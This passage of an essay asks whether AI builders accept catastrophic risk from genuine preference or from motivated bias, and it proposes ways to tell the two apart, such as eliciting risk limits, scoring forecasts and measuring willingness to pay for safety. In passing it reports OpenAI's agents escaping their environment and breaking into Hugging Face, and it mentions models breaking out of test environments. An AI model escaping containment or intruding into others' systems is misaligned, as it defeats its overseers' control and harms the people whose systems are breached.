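It also matters when people start to care about accuracy. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda describes, people showed less bias if they knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement, but telling them afterwards made no difference. A founder who starts to worry about accuracy only after years of defending the company may already have interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

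Kunda also raised the possibility that wanting to be accurate could strengthen wishful thinking, because people who would suffer badly for being wrong may work harder to justify what they already want to believe. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger bonuses for accuracy did not make wishful thinking noticeably worse, but participants were judging the tilt of a pattern, which leaves little room for argument. The danger to AI builders themselves still gives them a real reason to be accurate, especially those with the most control, but it is also frightening, and they might prefer not to think about it.

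### Values can bend too

A builder could estimate the risk correctly and still reason in a self-serving way about whether to accept it. Someone who wants to build AGI might become convinced of a person-affecting view, on which future generations count for little, because it would permit a higher risk. They would then accept more risk on the basis of an ethical view that came partly from their decision to build.

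The best evidence for this possibility comes from experiments in which researchers persuade people to do or say something that conflicts with their attitudes. People often then change their attitudes to match. Kunda says this happens mainly when people chose freely and could foresee bad consequences, which makes it harder for them to see themselves as decent and sensible. The change disappears if they have another way to feel good about themselves. Someone who joins an AI company despite believing that its work is dangerous has also chosen freely and can foresee bad consequences.

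The changes in these experiments were usually limited. People who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it than people who had not, but they still opposed it. By analogy, joining an AI company might raise someone's risk limit from 5% to 10%, but would be less likely to raise it to builder B's 60%. A career lasting years might change values more than a short experiment does, and the company's employees would hear one another's justifications every day.

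Beliefs about what is coming can also influence values. In a 1960 experiment by William McGuire, after researchers persuaded people that certain events were likely, they came to see those events as more desirable. Kunda suggests they wanted to think the future would be pleasant. A person who becomes convinced that AGI is inevitable might begin to welcome it, and only later find an ethical theory that explains why.

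Critics of AI can rationalise too. Someone who has built a career on preventing extinction has a personal motive to favour an ethical view that makes extinction overwhelmingly important. But having a motive to hold a view doesn't make the view false. Barnett's arguments for putting living people first would be just as strong or weak if he had no connection with an AI company.

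## How to tell a preference from a bias

A personal stake can raise the risk a builder will accept, lower their estimate of it, or both. In every case the builder may go ahead, so someone who sees only the decision can't tell which happened. Asking builders for their estimates helps, but they may not answer honestly, and an honest answer can still be wrong.

### Why choices alone can't settle it

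Someone who goes ahead with AGI shows that their estimate of the risk is below the highest risk they would accept, but doesn't reveal either number. Watching them make many more choices would not reveal the numbers either. In the next table, catastrophe scores 0 and not going ahead scores 100.

| Estimated risk | Score for success | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 105 | 5% |
| 10% | 129 | 22% |
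| 25% | 186 | 46% |
| 50% | 358 | 72% |

All four people go ahead, and all four would stop if their gain from success shrank by more than about 61%. If they valued everything else about a successful future in the same proportions, they would also agree on every other deal that left the risk unchanged. Yet the first person thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and the last thinks it is as likely as success.

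They agree because going ahead is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)(*S* − *N*) > *p*(*N* − *D*).

The left side is the chance of success times the gain from it, and the right side is the chance of catastrophe times the loss. A higher risk estimate doesn't change the decision if the person also values success enough to offset it. The hypothetical builder A is the person in the first row. Builder B, who estimates the risk at 25%, has a limit of 60% and so would accept a larger drop in the gain. If B's limit were 46%, B would make the same choices as A.

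The same thing happens with any number of outcomes, as Tsakas (2025) explains in *Belief identification by proxy*. Let *μ*(*s*) be how likely a person thinks a state of the world *s* is, and *u<sub>s</sub>* how much they would value what they get in that state. Their choices depend only on the products *μ*(*s*)*u<sub>s</sub>*. We can therefore replace *μ*(*s*) with other probabilities, *μ′*(*s*), and multiply each *u<sub>s</sub>* by *μ*(*s*)/*μ′*(*s*), without changing any choice.

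Economists call this the identification problem. They usually avoid it by assuming that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever happens. That assumption is reasonable for a bet on a football match between two teams the person doesn't care about, but not for a bet on whether AI will kill them.

### Mr Smith's bets

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to work out people's probabilities from the bets they accept. The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged the method in a private letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's example, in which Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to know how likely he thinks she is to survive.

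Suppose he thinks her chances of survival are 50%. If he would enjoy money only half as much after her death, he will prefer bets that pay if she lives, and someone using Savage's method would wrongly infer that he puts her chances at two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will pay nothing for a bet that she dies, and someone using the method would infer that he thinks her death is impossible.

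Savage admitted that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until someone found something better. He also suggested treating "$50 and the operation has failed" as a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Mr Smith would then have to consider impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails.

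A builder who refuses to bet on extinction at any odds may still think it quite likely, because dead people can't spend their winnings. A bet can avoid this problem by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But a person might also accept such a bet because they need the money now, or because they expect to be so rich after AGI that $200 will hardly matter.

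Paying forecasters for accuracy has the same problem. Someone may think a good outcome and a bad one are equally likely, but value money twice as much in the good one. Tsakas shows that under the most popular payment rule, this person does best by reporting a 67% chance of the good outcome. If money is worthless after a catastrophe, a forecaster does best by reporting zero risk, whatever they believe.

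### What economists have tried instead

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement people's real choices with choices under imaginary probabilities. Researchers might tell Mr Smith what to assume about his wife's chances, then ask him to compare gambles. Because his own beliefs don't affect those answers, researchers can use the answers to work out how much he values money in each outcome, and then infer his beliefs from his real bets.

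*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary starting probability and doesn't guarantee a unique result, though an earlier version by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Baccelli's more basic worry is that people can't really choose between gambles they would face while holding different beliefs, so their answers are closer to statements than to choices. He thinks any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

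*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) proposes an experiment to measure a person's beliefs separately from their preferences. According to Tsakas, the result approaches the person's true beliefs as the payments grow, so the experiment must be either extremely expensive or hypothetical. No researcher could offer a billionaire enough money to outweigh the hope of living for centuries.

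Tsakas's own method is cheaper. Suppose a paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. We ask her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. She says 80% and 40%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, her answers average to the known 50% only if she puts his chance of recovery at 25%, which implies a 10% chance if he gets the placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so her hopes don't distort her bets on these questions.

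Researchers could try something similar with AI builders, at least for disasters that someone would survive to be paid. But the method measures what people believe, not whether the belief is justified. Builders A and C both sincerely believe the risk is 2%, so a perfect version would return 2% for each.

### What leaders say the risk is

Statements are therefore necessary, despite their faults. Axios reports figures from Amodei, Musk and Hinton. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger, and IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* has a more recent answer from Hinton. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* quotes the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use.

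| Person | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Musk | Not given | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Hinton | Not given | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction within a decade |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Huang | September 2026 | 0% | End of the world by 2030 |

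Népszava's *A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget* also attributes to Amodei an estimated 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, without giving a date.

Amodei's 25% makes him look more like builder B than C, but it doesn't show how much risk he would accept for AI's benefits. If he alone decided whether anyone built AGI, going ahead at what he thought was a 25% risk would mean that he scored success above 133, with not going ahead at 100. But he doesn't decide alone, and his figure seems to cover everyone's AI, not just Anthropic's. If he thinks the risk would be 26% without Anthropic, he could continue even if he would accept no extra risk for AI's benefits. He may have a high limit, or he may think that abstaining would change little or make things worse. A high figure also doesn't prove that he is unbiased, because the evidence might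 support a higher one.

Altman has done the opposite and suggested a limit without an estimate. In July 2026 he declined to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*). When Fortune asked him in September about a 10% risk by the end of the decade, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that the risk would be unacceptable. He added that companies should act so as not to take it, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*). He also claimed that OpenAI has never taken such a risk and never would (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*).

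Taken literally, his answer means that his limit is below 6% and that he thinks the risk from OpenAI is under it, which is the pattern of builders A and C. But if he doesn't know how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can be confident that OpenAI is keeping it below his limit.

Someone may be willing to accept a high risk of catastrophe without having a personal stake in AI's benefits. Obsolete reports, citing several sources, that Larry Page thinks AI could kill us all but has privately dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist", because he sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. If this second-hand account is accurate, Page would accept a high risk because he doesn't think extinction would be so bad, even if he judged the odds correctly and didn't hope AI would help him live longer.

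Comparing leaders with other experts doesn't reveal who is biased, because the experts disagree so much. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. Builder C's 2% would be on the low side in this group but not unusual.

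### Reasons to distrust the figures

Leaders have reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement as an attempt to advertise Anthropic's technology shortly before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Huang accused people who make such claims of having "ulterior reasons". Huang has a commercial reason of his own to call AI safe, and 0% is a very confident estimate for something that has never happened.

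Obsolete argues that if talk of extinction helped sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies would do more of it, but most of them dismiss the danger. An employee at a leading AI company told Obsolete that, judging from very private conversations, the founders' concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous person's impression, but it fits what Coxon said when he left Anthropic. According to IBTimes, he claimed that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Amodei has said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, a line quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

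Some leaders have also changed what they say as their companies have grown. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that he left out this threat when he listed his concerns for Congress in 2023. Later that year he told an interviewer that he didn't think we would all go extinct.

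Altman's public statements fit at least three explanations for the change. He may have seen reassuring evidence, which would make him like A. OpenAI's success may have given him a motive to believe what he hoped was true, which would make him like C. Or he may still have thought the risk was high but stopped saying so, which would make him like B, except that he hides his estimate.

Even a sincere estimate may not mean much. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. When Hinton gave his 10% estimate, he admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it". According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. If Hubinger's "over 10%" means that he is very unsure and very worried, we can't sensibly subtract it from someone's 5% limit.

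### Asking for both numbers

The simplest test is to ask builders how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, as well as how large they think the risk is. If a personal stake has changed how much risk they will accept, their limit should be unusually high. If it has only biased them, their limit should be ordinary and their estimate of the risk too low.

The interviewer would have to specify the catastrophe, the period, and whether a rival would build AGI if this builder refused. It would also be better to ask for the highest risk the builder would accept before asking for their estimate of the actual risk, because someone who has just estimated the risk at 25% and is still going ahead may feel obliged to name a higher limit. A researcher could stipulate a series of risks, as doctors do in the standard gamble, and ask whether the builder would go ahead at 5%, at 10% and at 20%. Karni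 and his colleagues proposed roughly this for Mr Smith.

There is very little data of this kind. Journalists often ask AI leaders for their p(doom) but hardly ever for their limit, the highest risk they would accept. Aaronson volunteered a limit of 2%, and when Fortune asked Altman about a 10% risk, he rejected three figures in a row. Neither risked anything by answering this way, and a builder with a limit of 60% would have good reason not to say so.

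### Scoring forecasts

A builder who differs from others only in having a higher limit on acceptable risk should forecast as well as anyone else with the same information, while a biased builder should be too optimistic and forecast less accurately than unbiased outsiders who have seen the same evidence.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. The test would have to use forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a model will break out of its test environment within six months.

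Twenty such questions could be enough. Suppose the events are independent and C gives each a 2% chance when the evidence supports 25%. About five should happen. If C's 2% were right, the chance of five or more would be about one in 26,000. A single surprise is much weaker evidence. Altman told Fortune he was surprised when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, but well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised too.

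The scores would be more useful than any statement of p(doom), but someone who forecasts minor incidents well could still be wrong about superintelligence. An employee whose shares would fall after an incident could also report a higher risk than they believe, because a payment for predicting the incident would help offset their loss. Small prizes or public rankings would reduce this problem but not remove it.

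The main obstacle has been finding outsiders who know as much as insiders. In September 2026, some AI companies promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. If they keep that promise, staff and equally informed evaluators could make sealed forecasts before each new model is trained, and the two sets could be compared. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison yet.

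### Age, illness and children

Old or ill builders who simply want to live longer should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, but should give the same estimate of the risk. If hope is biasing them, their estimates should be lower as well. Parents of young children should accept less risk if they are thinking of their children's future. Parenthood could bias their estimates in either direction, since a frightened parent might dwell on the danger or refuse to believe in it.

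The best evidence so far concerns forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which do not vary with the forecaster's age in the way the Maes-Garreau law implies. It would be more relevant to know how AI builders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary with age, health or parenthood, but there is almost no data on this. Hinton is 78, and his estimate is about as high as those of much younger people. However, he is a single case, and he no longer works for an AI company, so he has less to defend than a founder of the same age.

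A comparison between old and young builders would be hard to interpret because older people in the field have spent longer watching predictions about AI fail, and more of them run organizations. Following the same people over time would be better. If someone's estimate of the risk fell sharply in the month after a serious diagnosis, with no news about AI safety to explain it, bias would be the most likely reason. If they asked for a faster launch but gave the same estimate as before, that would look like a preference.

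### Changing only the stake

In an experiment, researchers could give two groups of AI engineers the same safety report on an unnamed system and tell only one group that they would own shares in it. Any difference between the groups' average risk estimates, beyond chance, would mean the stake had changed what they believed. If the shareholders gave the same estimates but more of them voted to deploy the system, the stake would have changed how much risk they were willing to accept.

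Researchers would need to ask for the estimates directly or use a method like Tsakas's. If they inferred beliefs from bets, the shareholders might bet differently just because money would now be worth more to them in one outcome than the other, and this could look like bias.

The laboratory experiments on wishful thinking use this design, but with card games, striped patterns and small prizes. Nobody appears to have run one with AI builders and a stake large enough to matter to them. Making someone believe they were dying would be unethical, and no research budget could offer a founder a meaningful amount of money.

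Real careers provide a rough test. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His new position did not stop him from warning the public. But a seat on a safety committee is not much like a founder's shareholding, and a person who joins such a committee has good reason to take the danger seriously.

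People who leave are no easier to interpret. Coxon gave up his job and then called the danger extreme, but he presumably left because he already thought so. It would be more informative if someone lost their stake for an unrelated reason, such as a company merger, and then raised their estimate of the danger.

### Other ways to live longer

A builder who hopes AGI will extend their life should also welcome other things that might do so, such as cryonics or conventional research on ageing. This is true whether the hope works through preference or bias, so Altman's investment in Retro and Kurzweil's arrangement with Alcor can be evidence that they have a stake, but not of what effect it has.

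A preference and a bias respond differently when the alternative to AGI improves. Suppose ordinary medicine found a way to give everyone another 1,000 years, and AGI would give them 1,400. On Bostrom's simplest comparison, in which people launch AGI now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 29%, because they would have far more to lose. Someone who had been accepting a high risk in order to live longer should become much more cautious without changing their estimate of the risk. If someone had instead been telling themselves that AGI was safe because they needed it to save them, their estimate of the risk should rise, even though nothing about AI had changed.

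No such treatment exists, so we have no data from this test. The test would also show which stake mattered. A cure for ageing would not satisfy a builder who wanted to be first, so their limit on acceptable risk might hardly change. It might even fall a little, since they would now have centuries to achieve something else.

### Paying to lower the risk

Baccelli describes an archer who is offered $100 if he misses a target. He may miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is weak evidence of how good he thinks his aim is. AI builders are more like the archer than like Mr Smith, because their efforts affect how likely a catastrophe is. This influence makes bets harder to interpret, but the economist Jacques Drèze saw that it could also help separate beliefs from values.

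In the decision rule, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01(*S* − *D*) to someone who is going ahead, whatever they think the starting risk is. That is about 1 point for A and 2.5 points for B, on the scale where not going ahead scores 100. B seems the most reckless of the three but has the most to lose if the project fails, so B should sacrifice the most for the same reduction in risk.

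The difference is much larger for a measure that removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. A thinks it lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8%, and should give up about 0.2 points for it. B thinks it lowers the risk from 25% to 22.5%, and should give up about 6 points, or 30 times as much. C has the same beliefs as A and would give up the same amount.

Builders can accept a delay in exchange for lower risk. If waiting lowers the risk by 10% a year, a healthy 40-year-old B who wants a longer life should want everyone to wait for more than a decade. A and C think the risk is already so low that waiting isn't worthwhile. A healthy builder who says the risk is 25% and still opposes an enforceable delay must have some other reason. They may be impatient for a better life, want to be first, or believe that waiting would make AI little safer. They may also not believe the 25% figure.

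This test has more evidence than most of the others, but competition makes that evidence hard to interpret. A company that waits alone may just lose its place, so we can infer little about its leaders' estimates or limits from its refusal to wait. The calls for a slower pace in September 2026, and Anthropic's short delay afterwards, required too little sacrifice to help distinguish between the builders. Altman told Fortune he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI was acting "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. If he did so, that would be far better evidence than his promise.

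### Builders A, B and C

The next table assumes that B's high limit comes from a personal stake and that C's low estimate comes from hope, not simple ignorance.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and limit | 2% and 5% | 25% and 60% | 2% and 5% |
| Forecasts of smaller events | Accurate | Accurate | Too optimistic |
| Estimate if the stake disappeared | Stays at 2% | Stays at 25% | Rises towards 25% |
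| Limit if the stake disappeared | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Enforceable delay, if aged 40 | Sees no need | Wants more than a decade | Sees no need |
| Sacrifice to remove a tenth of the risk | 0.2 points | 6 points | 0.2 points |

B is fairly easy to identify if B answers honestly or has a chance to pay for safety. We can tell A from C only by scoring their forecasts or removing their stake, and these are the tests for which we have the least data on AI builders. If C had misread the evidence for reasons other than hope, removing the stake would change nothing, and only scoring the forecasts would reveal the mistake.

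A real builder may have both B's preferences and C's error, as in the earlier example where the prospect of a longer life changed both the limit and the estimate. Without that prospect, both numbers would return to their original values and the builder would stop. A researcher who recorded only the decision would see that the stake mattered, but would need both numbers to see that it had changed the limit as well as the estimate.
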